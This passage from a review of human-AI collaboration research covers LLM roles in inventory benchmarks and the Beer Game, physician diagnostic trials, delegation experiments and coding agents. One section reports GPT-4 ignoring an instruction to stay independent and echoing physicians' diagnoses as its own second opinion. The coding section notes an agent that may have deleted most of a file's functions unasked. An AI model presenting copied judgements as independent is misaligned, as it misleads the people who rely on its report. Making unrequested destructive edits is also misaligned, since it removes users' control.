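Mode B's high average could still come from weaker players copying the model and stronger ones ignoring it. Ruling this out would require knowing how the same person would have done in the same game with and without the model. Each person played each game only once, so nobody can observe this directly.

Baek and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating a lower bound on the share of people who gain from working with the model. A person's fallback is the higher of the score they would get without the model and the score the model would get without them. If 80% of people have a fallback of 0.5 or less, and 70% score more than 0.5 when they work with the model, then at least 80 + 70 − 100 = 50% of people are in both groups. Everyone in both groups scores higher with the model than their fallback, so at least half of all people gain.

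The same argument works at any threshold *t*. If *G*(*t*) is the share of people whose fallback is at most *t*, and *F*(*t*) is the share who score at most *t* with the model, then

share who gain ≥ *G*(*t*) − *F*(*t*).

The best lower bound comes from the threshold where this difference is largest. Random assignment makes it possible to estimate *F* from the people who played a game in Mode B and *G* from different people who played it in Mode A, after replacing any score below the model's with the model's score.

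This gives lower bounds of 60.5%, 30.2% and 35.9% in the three games. The true shares could be much higher, because the bound assumes the least favourable way of matching the two groups. But the bounds could also be inflated by chance, because the method takes the largest gap between the two groups, and there will usually be some gap even if the groups don't really differ. With about 21 people in each group, chance alone would typically produce a gap of nearly 20 points. The 60.5% is far above that, but the other two figures are less convincing.

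The average person's gain over their fallback is also uncertain, since it was clearly above zero in only one of the three games. When Baek and colleagues pool the games, the average gain is 0.019 (*p* = 0.064), compared with 0.050 for the group. The individual test is harder to pass because the fallback assumes that each person knows in advance whether they or the model will do better. The experiment gives good evidence that people with the model do better as a group, but weaker evidence that the average person outperforms both their own earlier method and the model.

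### When deliveries become unreliable

The same researchers also compared ways of combining the model and the algorithm without people. Their benchmark, InventoryBench, contains 1,320 games, of which 720 use invented demand and 600 use sales records for 200 H&M products. Orders arrive immediately in a third of the games and after four weeks in another third. In the rest, each order is equally likely to take one week, take two weeks, take three weeks or never arrive.

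In one combination, the model forecasts demand and the algorithm turns the forecast into an order. In the other, the algorithm recommends an order and the model makes the final decision. Over the whole benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.501 when it supplied the forecast and 0.538 when it made the decision. Alone, the model scored 0.494 and the algorithm scored 0.445.

The better combination depends on whether deliveries are reliable, so the overall result is misleading. When deliveries are reliable, the model does best as a forecaster. With steadily rising demand, its forecasts raised the algorithm's score from 0.626 to 0.791, because the algorithm on its own kept averaging in old, lower sales. The algorithm is better than the model at the arithmetic of stock and delays.

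If deliveries can get lost, the algorithm's calculation goes wrong, and the model does better when it makes the final decision. One game involved a strap top that sold about 230 a week. By week 10, the algorithm counted 936 tops as in stock or on their way and recommended ordering none. But three earlier shipments were well overdue, and Gemini concluded that they were lost. It reduced the count to 390, estimated a shortfall of about 300, and ordered 210.

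The algorithm couldn't have recovered by waiting, because lost goods never arrive and so it never removes them from its count. As more orders disappear, the count of missing goods grows until it exceeds the target, and the algorithm then stops ordering unless its demand forecast rises. If the model only supplies a better forecast, the algorithm still subtracts the missing goods. The model's discovery helps only if the model makes the final decision or is allowed to correct the count.

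A model that makes the final decision can also add its own mistakes. In a game where demand varied randomly around 100, one week's demand was 145. Gemini treated this as a new trend and forecast 145 to 150 for the next week. Demand was 115 that week and 89 the week after. Across such steady games with immediate delivery and equal costs for a missed sale and a leftover item, the algorithm scored 0.78 and the model alone scored 0.62.

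Gemini also hardly adjusted to costs. When a leftover item cost as much as a sale earned, it ended 74% of weeks with stock left over. When a sale earned 19 times what a leftover item cost, which justified a large safety margin, this rose only to 76%. The algorithm's share rose from 47% to 60%. The share ranged from 67% to 74% when the model decided with the algorithm's advice, and from 59% to 69% when the model only forecast. Orders responded less to the cost of mistakes as the final decision moved further from the algorithm.

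### The same role with three models

Baek and colleagues ran each role with Gemini 3 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, all small, fast versions of their makers' models. *SabreAgent* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the scores from the published results for each delivery condition. The table combines these scores for invented and real demand, weighted by the number of games.

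| Role | Model | Immediate delivery | Four-week delay | Unreliable delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | None | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Model forecasts, algorithm orders | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| | Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| | GPT-5 Mini | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Algorithm advises, model orders | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| | Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
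| | GPT-5 Mini | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Model alone | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| | Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| | GPT-5 Mini | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Best possible with perfect foresight | None | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

When deliveries are reliable, switching models changes the score by less than 0.04 in either role that combines the model with the algorithm. Changing the model's role can matter much more. With a four-week delay, Grok scores 0.24 alone and 0.43 or 0.44 with the algorithm, depending on its role. A company in this position would gain more from changing the model's role than from looking for a better model.

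When deliveries are unreliable, the choice of model matters a lot. If the model makes the final decision with the algorithm's advice, replacing GPT-5 Mini with Gemini raises the score by 0.21. Moving Gemini from forecasting to deciding raises its score by 0.14, but the same change raises GPT-5 Mini's by only 0.01, because it rarely works out what has happened to the missing orders. Baek and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 Mini also tends to ignore the algorithm's recommendations.

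Giving a model more authority helps only if the model can use it well. The best role reversed for Gemini and Grok when deliveries failed, but hardly did for GPT-5 Mini. When deliveries were unreliable, even Grok did slightly better if it never saw the algorithm's number.

These results limit what one can conclude from the classroom game. In that game, moving one model from advisor to controller with guidance lowered performance by 0.072. In the benchmark, replacing Gemini with GPT-5 Mini in the deciding role lowered it by 0.077 on average over all conditions. The two effects are about equally large, but they come from different games, and only one involved people. Testing whether a model's role matters more than the choice of model when people take part would require repeating the classroom experiment with at least two models.

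The 440 games with unreliable delivery also cover only two sequences of delays and losses. Liu and colleagues point out that the benchmark uses one fixed sequence for all the invented products and another for all the real ones. Different sequences could change the ranking.

### A better algorithm

Liu and colleagues at the Chinese retailer JD.com built SabreAgent, which instead uses a language model only while engineers are designing the system. The model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, read each product description and drew a curve of how demand should vary over the year. It also proposed ordering rules for unreliable deliveries, which a program tested on simulated games. Of 52 proposals, one made it into the final system. After that, the system placed every order using statistical forecasts and fixed procedures, without the model.

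SabreAgent scored 0.631 on the benchmark, compared with 0.538 for the best earlier method, and it scored highest in every delivery condition. Most of the improvement did not depend on the language model, since the system still scored 0.618 without the model's two contributions. SabreAgent needed 674 calls to the model during design, whereas consulting a model every week of every game would take 64,200.

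SabreAgent also handles lost orders without any reasoning in words. It compares the change in total stock in transit with the deliveries that have just arrived, and so detects one week later whether an order was lost. It then updates its estimate of how often orders get through. Its lead over earlier methods that let Gemini decide with the algorithm's advice is largest with a four-week delay (0.13) and is 0.11 with unreliable deliveries.

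The algorithm in the classroom game was therefore a weak baseline. A constant stock target, if the best one is chosen for each game in hindsight, scores 0.589 on the benchmark, higher than all ten published methods. Nobody could choose targets this way in practice, but the score shows how much room the original algorithm left for improvement. Some of what people and the model added in the classroom may have been corrections that better software would have made unnecessary. Nobody has yet tested how much a person adds to SabreAgent.

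Liu and colleagues tested what a model adds by letting DeepSeek adjust SabreAgent's weekly orders, within limits, in 124 of the games. The adjustments lowered the score by 0.030 (standard error 0.011) for real products with a four-week delay and raised it by 0.010 (standard error 0.005) for real products with unreliable deliveries. The other four changes were too small to distinguish from chance. This agrees with the earlier pattern that a model in charge of individual orders is more useful when deliveries fail, although the benefit here is tiny.

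The researchers made two design choices after seeing summary results from the benchmark, which may have slightly inflated SabreAgent's results. The benchmark also favors this sort of system because it reveals demand even when the shelf is empty, and placing an order costs nothing. Still, the lead of 0.09 is much larger than the model's contribution to it, and companies shouldn't assume they must choose between a model that advises every week and one that decides every week.

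Another benchmark, *gym-invmgmt*, supports a similarly modest role for language models. Barati and Hu (2026) used it to compare optimisation methods, simple rules and learned controllers in 22 main scenarios. They included a language model that could set the parameters of an ordering policy within limits, but judged it more suitable for diagnosis than for managing stock autonomously.

### When every link is an agent

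The games so far involve one product in one shop. In a supply chain, the shop's order becomes the wholesaler's demand, so an odd decision can spread up the chain. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) studied this with the Beer Game, a classic teaching exercise in which a retailer orders from a wholesaler, the wholesaler from a distributor, and the distributor from a factory. Deliveries take time, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. In the study, a language model filled each position, and the models ran the chain for 25 weeks.

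The experiment compared the models' results with those of more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions. On average, GPT-5 mini had costs 33% lower than the student teams, and Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, had costs 77% lower. With shared information and spending limits, the best arrangement saved up to 80%.

But the same models gave very different results when Long and colleagues ran exactly the same game 30 times:

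| Model | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

The published savings imply that student teams' costs averaged roughly 5,900 to 6,900. GPT-5 mini's worst run therefore cost considerably more than the average student run, even though the model's average was much lower.

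Long and colleagues call this growing inconsistency "agent bullwhip", after the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in customer demand cause ever larger swings in orders further up the chain. The agents' orders differed between runs even when demand was exactly four units every week. The differences were small at the retailer, larger further up the chain, and larger in later weeks, because an unusual order changes the stock and backlog on which the next decision is based.

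Asking the model 10 or even 100 times and taking the most common answer didn't fix this. If a model regularly fails to account for goods that are on their way, most of its answers will contain the same mistake. Limiting each agent's budget worked better, because an agent that ran short of goods could no longer respond with an enormous order. The limit cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick.

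Training the model further helped more. The researchers trained Qwen on simulated games, rewarding decisions that led to lower costs than comparable decisions in other runs. Its average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, its worst cost from 2,847 to 1,353, and the standard deviation from 26% of the average to 13%. All four positions shared one model in this training. When the researchers trained a separate model for each position, using only that position's costs, extreme orders persisted. This could be a problem for supply chains whose positions belong to different companies.

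*A New Behavioral Experimental Paradigm*, a 2025 study, was more optimistic, finding that language models quickly settle into rational, stable behaviour in inventory experiments with many rounds. The two findings may be compatible, since a model can become stable within each run but behave differently from one run to the next. A company choosing a controller should care about both stability within a run and consistency across runs. It can check the latter by running the same simulated month many times before letting the model place a real order.

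Long and colleagues found that the choice of model affected performance more than anything else they varied. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%. But the models controlled the orders in every arrangement that used them, and the students played without a model's advice. The experiment therefore can't show whether a person advised by a model would have done better than the models alone, or prevented the most expensive runs.

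## Experiments on who goes first and who delegates

The stock game changed several things besides who had the final say, but other experiments change less. Some leave the person in charge and vary only whether she sees the model's answer before or after forming her own. Others vary whether the person passes cases to the model or the model passes cases to the person.

### The model's opinion first or second

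In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. The physicians used GPT-4, instructed to act as a diagnostic colleague. Twenty-seven pasted each case into the model at the start and could use its answer while writing their own. The other 43 first answered with conventional resources such as Google and medical databases, then pasted the case and their answers into the model and kept or revised their answers after reading its response. In both groups, the model could compare its diagnoses with the physician's and criticise each set. Physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from marked it on a 19-point scale.

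| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Model gives the second opinion | 82% |
| Model gives the first opinion | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% or 90% |

The article reports the model's own score as 90% in its abstract and 87% in its results. The higher figure may be the median, which was 89.5%. With either figure, both arrangements show augmentation but not complementarity.

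The two orders differed by 3.0 points overall, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 7.6. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it can't rule out a modest advantage for seeing the model's answer first.

The order mattered more for the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts of the test closest to an actual decision. Physicians who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on these parts (95% interval 1.1 to 16). Diagnosis and next steps carry only 4 of the 19 marks, so the advantage adds less than two points to the total score. The two groups scored almost the same on the other 15 marks, which were mostly for evidence for and against each possible diagnosis. The trial's preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), describes the comparison on diagnosis and next steps as a t-test on cases. This test treats several cases from one physician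 as if they came from different physicians, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

The 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who later received a second opinion. Their seven-point gain therefore includes whatever they would have gained from looking at the case again, and the trial had no group that took a second look without the model. The physicians who saw the model first never worked without it, so their ten-point gain is measured against the other group's first answers.

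In an earlier trial with the same cases, access to ordinary GPT-4 had not significantly improved physicians' scores. The model alone had a median score of 92% in that trial, about the same as in the new one. Everett and colleagues therefore credit the improvement to the new way of working rather than to a better model. This is plausible, but a smaller share of physicians in the new trial were using generative AI for the first time (8%, compared with 32% in the earlier trial).

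### A second opinion that copies the first

A second opinion is most useful if whoever gives it hasn't been swayed by the first. To ensure this, the prompt quoted in the preprint instructed the model to analyse the case "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input", but the model didn't reliably follow that instruction.

After a team member noticed the problem in the transcripts, Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases, half from each arrangement. When the model had seen the physician's answers, its supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When it had not seen them, its list contained all three of a comparable physician's diagnoses in 3%. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

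The physicians had pasted in the case and their answers together. A language model produces its reply from all the text in its input, and telling it to disregard some of that text doesn't remove it. The software could instead send the case alone, save the model's answer, and only then send the physician's answer.

Copying makes agreement look more informative than it is. In Amin and colleagues' example of a rare disease, a second positive finding can justify treatment only if it is independent of the first. If the model reports the disease only because the doctor did, the patient is no more likely to be ill, yet the doctor now has a confident-sounding second opinion that matches her own. GPT-4o showed the same weakness in Chappidi and colleagues' radiology test.

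People's diagnoses can still be useful to a model. The trade article *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* describes a small study in which models improved after receiving several people's pooled diagnoses. A pooled list may be more useful than one physician's guess because it includes ideas from more people.

Combining separately collected opinions also seems to work when all the opinions come from models. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) had models write independent opinions in the roles of different medical specialists, then merge them into a joint report. The joint reports scored higher than the main specialist's opinion on all five criteria that applied to both, though some of the gain could come from the extra computation. Report quality depended more on the choice of model than on the format of the answer, which is evidence against a general rule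 that arrangements matter more than models. However, the reports were scored by a model calibrated on physicians' ratings, and no physician used them to make a decision.

### Advice during the work or after it

A physician can also see the model's answer while she reads the case. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared this concurrent arrangement with a serial one, in which physicians diagnosed each case alone and then reviewed the model's answer. The study's system, PULSE, combines a medically trained language model with a search of published research. The test used 82 difficult cases of hormone disorders, and another model, GPT-5.1, judged whether each diagnosis matched the reference answer.

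| Arrangement | Who took part | Main diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 5 junior specialists | 34.6% on average |
| Physicians alone | 5 residents | 23.4% on average |
| PULSE alone | Nobody | 57.3% |
| Serial | 5 junior specialists | 47.6% to 56.1% |
| Concurrent | 3 junior specialists | 45.1% to 59.8% |
| Concurrent | 3 residents | 48.8% to 62.2% |

Both arrangements helped a great deal, but their ranges overlap so much that neither is clearly better. The best physician in the serial group got one fewer case right than PULSE did alone. At least two people in the concurrent group outscored PULSE, by two and four cases, but among six people whose results varied this widely, some would probably outscore it by luck.

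The larger difference was in how closely physicians followed the model. The correlation between the physician being right and PULSE being right ranged from 0.72 to 0.88 in the serial group and from 0.29 to 0.75 in the concurrent group. Physicians in the concurrent group were right when PULSE was wrong in up to 17.1% of cases, and wrong when PULSE was right in up to 24.4%.

The physicians who committed to an answer first ended up closer to the model than those who saw its answer from the start, even though committing first is commonly suggested as a way to protect people's independence. Perhaps people who have already struggled with a case tend to accept or reject a finished answer whole, while people who see the answer from the start combine it with their own thinking. Or the groups may have differed. The physicians who saw the model's answer from the start were an additional set of people,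 half of them less experienced, and the unaided averages don't include them.

According to Qian (2026), in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies by Liu and colleagues (a different group from the one that built SabreAgent) found that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than in a sequential hand-off, where one party passed the case to the other. The meta-analysis also found complementarity less often than expected. The first finding fits Everett and colleagues' trial, where physicians who saw the model's answer first did slightly better and also had that answer while they worked. But "sequential hand-off" can describe very different procedures, and many of the systems in the meta-analysis are probably not language models.

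The evidence for early advice is therefore modest, and early advice has a drawback that accuracy scores don't measure. If the physician sees the model's answer from the start, the hospital can't learn what she would have decided alone, so it can't tell whether the model helps her. Asking for her answer first on a random share of cases would record her unaided decisions. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 140 studies and finds that most measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes, which gives hospitals another reason to collect their own data.

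### Who passes cases to whom

In all these trials, the physician decides every case. Delegation divides the cases between the person and the model, so that only one of them decides each case. Either can choose which cases to give the other.

The best-known comparison of the two predates current language models. *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) used a program that recognises what is in a photograph. The 2019 working paper, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, gives the details. In 2018, 449 people recruited online sorted 100 photographs, choosing among ten labels for each and earning five cents for each correct answer. Some could press a button to give a photograph to the program. They knew its overall accuracy but not what it would answer.

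| Arrangement | Photographs labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People may delegate to the model | 74.0% |
| Model alone | 77.0% |
| Model delegates to people | 87.0% |

The model gave each of its answers a score that served as an estimated chance of being right. If the score was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone, the person's answer counted instead. Without delegating, the model would have had to eliminate 10 of every 23 mistakes to reach the same 87% accuracy.

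People gained little from the same opportunity. Their 2.4-point improvement over people working alone could be due to chance, and they would have done better by delegating every photograph. They delegated easy photographs more often as difficulty rose, but difficulty made no difference to how often they delegated photographs that fewer than 70% of people got right.

In a second experiment with 453 people, Fügener and colleagues asked everyone to rate their certainty from 1 to 4 and advised one group to delegate unless their certainty was 4. In another group, the software delegated automatically by the same rule. People who received the advice largely followed it, which suggests that a dislike of relying on a machine does not explain the first experiment's results. Yet accuracy rose by only 1.9 points with the advice, which could be chance, and by 2.7 points with automatic delegation. Neither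 group did significantly better than the model alone.

People seem to have had some "metaknowledge", an accurate sense of what they themselves know, although the researchers conclude that they lacked it. In the group without advice, people were right on 43% of the photographs they kept at certainty 1, and on 52%, 68% and 87% at the higher levels, so they were still wrong about one time in eight when they felt certain. The model's scores averaged 76.9%, and it got 77% right. People and the model each knew only the other's average accuracy, so whichever could better judge its own answers delegated better.

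The 87% figure may not hold in real work, because Fügener and colleagues calculated it afterwards by pairing the model with people who had labelled all 100 photographs. None of these people knew they were labelling photographs the model had passed on. An employee who receives only blurry photographs all day may get bored, or may try harder.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of language-model assistants, notes that delegation by AI has generally helped teams more consistently than delegation by people. The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues tested delegation from a language model to people, who actually received only some of the cases. Selective automation beat the model alone by only 1.4 points, compared with ten points in the photograph experiment. This is probably because people also struggled with the statements on which GPT-4o was unsure, so passing those statements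 to them helped little.

Language models can also delegate to each other. In *MetaCogAgent* (2026), three models specialising in reasoning, retrieval and coding shared 700 tasks. They handed over harder tasks more often (10.5% of easy tasks, 25.5% of medium ones and 41.5% of hard ones). In 83.5% of handovers, the task went to a model with higher accuracy than the one that gave it up. No people took part, so a company would still need to test whether models that can recognise when to hand a task to a better model can also recognise when to hand one to its staff.

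*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) describes deciding what to delegate to a language model as work in itself, since users must monitor their own understanding and confidence. If the results with photographs carry over to language models, many users will choose badly what to delegate and not notice.

### Rules set in advance

When the model decides what to delegate, it relies on its confidence, which would be unreliable in the week of the road closure. A person can instead decide beforehand where the model may act. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) tested this on online comment moderation in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, again using an older kind of model.

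The participants were 240 online workers. Each searched a collection of comments for a word, looked at which comments the model judged abusive, and decided whether to trust the model on comments containing that word. If they trusted it, the word became a rule. The model could then report only comments that contained one of the chosen words and that it judged abusive. Everyone had to write at least ten rules. In a comparison group without the model, a rule reported every comment containing the word, as many Reddit moderators' rules do.

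Lai and colleagues mainly measured precision, the share of reported comments that really were abusive. Combining people's word rules with the model gave higher precision than the model alone on both collections of comments they tested. On Wikipedia comments, the kind the model was trained on, the combination also beat the rules alone, which is complementarity by this measure. On Reddit comments, which were unfamiliar to the model, it did not beat the rules alone. Some words were almost always abusive there, so adding the model helped little.

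Giving participants more information about the model didn't improve their rules. Some saw a list of the words the model relied on most. On Reddit, their rules taken together were less precise than those of people who saw only the model's judgements, perhaps because the list drew them to words that influenced the model's judgements rather than words on which those judgements were reliable.

Precision doesn't count abusive comments that the rules miss, so someone could score well with a few very safe rules that catch almost nothing. Lai and colleagues discouraged this by paying ten cents for every 100 abusive comments reported and deducting ten cents for every 100 harmless ones. Precision was still a reasonable priority, because when the researchers had earlier tried a version of the model on a real Reddit community, the moderators asked them to switch it off for reporting too many harmless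 comments.

The shop manager could write a similar rule that lets the model order sunscreen by itself except in weeks when the street is closed. Unlike the guidance in the stock game, this rule only determines who decides that week, so the model doesn't have to turn "expect fewer customers" into a number. But the rule works only if she thinks of street closures before one happens, whereas Lai and colleagues' participants had a searchable collection of past comments to help them come up with rules.

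### Working with the programmer or for the programmer

A study of programming assistants comes closer to the choice between advisor and controller. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) compared GitHub Copilot with OpenHands in the spring of 2025. Copilot suggests code and answers questions, while the programmer runs the program and sets up the computer. OpenHands is an agent that takes a description of the task, edits files, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again.

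Twenty students who regularly used Copilot but had never used an agent worked for 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with an agent. The tasks included fixing faults in widely used software and analysing data from the web. Participants solved 25% of the tasks with Copilot and 60% with the agent, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.02). These percentages probably represent 5 and 12 successes out of 20, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger than 35 percentage points.

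Successful participants spent an average of 25.1 minutes with Copilot and 12.5 minutes with the agent, not counting the time when the agent was working. With that time included, the agent's average was 27.9 minutes. One participant wrote, "im just kind of sitting there". The agent therefore saves programmers time only if they have something else to do while it works.

The agent always used Claude Sonnet 3.7, while participants using Copilot could choose among several models of roughly equal ability. The agent could also do things that Copilot could not, which is a bigger problem for the comparison. With Copilot, people lost a lot of time installing the right software, which the agent did without being asked. They solved the data-analysis tasks only with the agent, because those tasks required collecting material from websites. An assistant with the same abilities that asked permission before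 every step might have done as well, though more slowly.

Chen and colleagues chose tasks that existing agents had not solved. The 60% success rate is therefore weak evidence that people and the agent together did better than the agent would have done alone. Confirming this would require testing the same agent on the same tasks, with the same amount of time, without a person.

People had more trouble following what the agent did. Slightly more than half said they understood Copilot's output better, although this result could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). One participant had to ask the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and another complained of receiving ten new files, each over 1,000 lines long. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* warns that as agents take on longer tasks, users have fewer chances to step in, and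 more depends on their first instructions and their final check.

Newer designs let people switch between the two ways of working. In *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), users of one version of a system can carry out each operation on their records themselves or hand it to a language-model agent. Researchers can therefore observe what people delegate, whereas surveys such as Lubars and Tan's recorded only what people said they would delegate. The operations also differ in risk, since looking up a record does no harm but deleting one might. *Plan-Then-Execute* studied an intermediate arrangement for tasks such as booking flights, in which the agent first writes a plan and the user can inspect it and intervene before and during the work.

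### What happens if the person does nothing

Baum and Laux's test is whether a decision would be made if the person did nothing. Applying it to each of these experiments shows how closely the experiment resembles the move from advisor to controller.

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | What the person sees before the result counts |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives a first or second opinion | Nobody makes a diagnosis | The case and the model's answer |
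| Person may delegate to the model | The photograph has no label | The photograph, but not the model's answer |
| Model delegates to the person | The model's answers stand on the cases it keeps | Only the cases it passes on |
| Rules set in advance | The model acts wherever an existing rule applies | Past comments, while writing the rules |
| Coding copilot | Nobody finishes the program | Each suggestion |
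| Coding agent | The agent writes the program, but nobody puts it to use | The finished program |
| Controller in the stock game | The order goes out | Nothing about that order, except in the weeks when the game pauses |

The experiments on order change when the model gives its advice but not who decides, so they measure how much results can vary while the model remains an advisor. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the total score varied little, but the order still changed how independent the model's advice was. Delegation transfers the authority to decide, one case at a time. When Fügener and colleagues reversed who delegated to whom, results differed by 13 points with the same model and the same photographs. This is the clearest evidence here that an arrangement can matter a great deal, but it doesn't show that arrangements matter more than models, because the study tested only one model.

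The coding agent resembles a controller while it works, but the programmer decides whether to use the finished program. Its success is therefore compatible with the stock game, in which giving the model control lowered the score. Both the programmer and the agent can run the code and discard it if it fails, and the agent can do this many times in half an hour. A stock controller's mistake, such as ordering too many swimsuits, becomes apparent weeks later, when the shop already owns them.

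The shop could copy the programmers by letting the model prepare all 4,000 orders on Sunday night and hold them until the manager releases them on Monday. Orders would again need her approval. But she can't test an order the way programmers test code, so she would have to spot the sunscreen mistake among 4,000 reasonable-looking numbers.

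## Whether a better model helps when a person keeps the last word

A shop that wants better orders but also wants its manager to approve them can buy a better model. How much this helps depends on how much of the model's improvement remains in her final orders. Most researchers have compared people with and without one particular model, which can't show how much a better model would help. A few have given people the same tasks with models of very different quality.

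### A hundred experiments with people in charge

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, the AI was an advisor, meaning that a person made the final decision after receiving its input. Most of the AI systems were older ones, since ChatGPT came out only in November 2022.

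Vaccaro and colleagues put all 370 results on one scale, Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation, with a slight correction for small samples. If managers' results typically vary by 10 good orders around their average, a *g* of 0.64 means 6.4 more good orders, and a *g* of −0.23 means 2.3 fewer.

| Person and AI together, compared with | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
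|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, when choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, when creating something open-ended | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

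On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (augmentation), but not better than whichever of the two did best alone (complementarity). The last two rows matter most for anyone considering an upgrade. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, but when the AI was better, adding people made its results worse.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment with two tasks, in which the participant pool, the interface and the AI's accuracy (73%) were the same for both. People spotting fake hotel reviews got 55% right alone and 69% with the AI, which was less than the AI got alone. People identifying birds got 81% right alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who do little better than chance have no basis for choosing between the AI's answer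 and their own.

If a shop's model became better than its manager, the shop would move from the bottom row of the table to the one above. The manager would still do better with the model than without it. People improved slightly more on their unaided results when the AI was the better of the two (*g* = 0.74), but they closed only part of the gap between themselves and the AI. This inference draws on different experiments with different tasks, and the results varied far more than chance would explain, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular job.

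Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this is partly because participants had no chance to learn. They re-examined the same 74 papers and found that a typical participant had one session of about 30 cases, no practice, and no information about which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

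When people received both explanations and feedback, the person and model together tended to beat the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.30, interval −0.18 to 0.48). When people received explanations but no feedback, the pair did worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). No study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies that provided it may differ in other ways. It is still plausible that feedback helps, because an explanation is useful to a manager only if she has learned what the model's explanations look like when it is wrong. Players in the stock game saw demand every week, and they did beat the model.

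### Physicians with GPT-4 and its successors

Goh, Gallo and colleagues ran the diagnosis trial whose cases Everett and colleagues later reused (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). In late 2023, they tested 50 physicians, half of whom could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Those with GPT-4 scored 2 points higher than the others, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that this rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

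GPT-4 alone scored far higher than either group. However, the researchers had refined the model's instructions beforehand and gave it each case in full, while the physicians asked it whatever they liked. Part of the gap may therefore reflect differences in prompting skill rather than physicians rejecting the model's advice, and the trial did not distinguish between these explanations.

The same group's next trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), tested physicians on deciding what to do for a patient. Ninety-two physicians worked through up to five cases in which details emerged step by step. This time GPT-4 helped, raising scores by 6.5 points after statistical adjustment (interval 2.7 to 10.2). Physicians who used it did about as well as the model alone and spent about two minutes longer on each case than those who didn't.

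The scoring favoured long answers because it gave points for good suggestions without deducting any for bad ones. Adjusting for length reduced the advantage to 3.7 points. All the scores look low because the marking scheme listed every reasonable action. The trial's preprint, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), warns against reading a score of 40% as a pass or a fail.

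| Trial | Model | Physicians without it | Physicians with it | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Deciding on care | GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Kidney disease | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, another review, lists four possible reasons why the two GPT-4 trials had different results: the task, the available information, the scoring and how physicians used the model. Physicians using GPT-4 matched it in the trial where it scored only 8 points above unaided colleagues, but barely improved in the trial where it led by 18.

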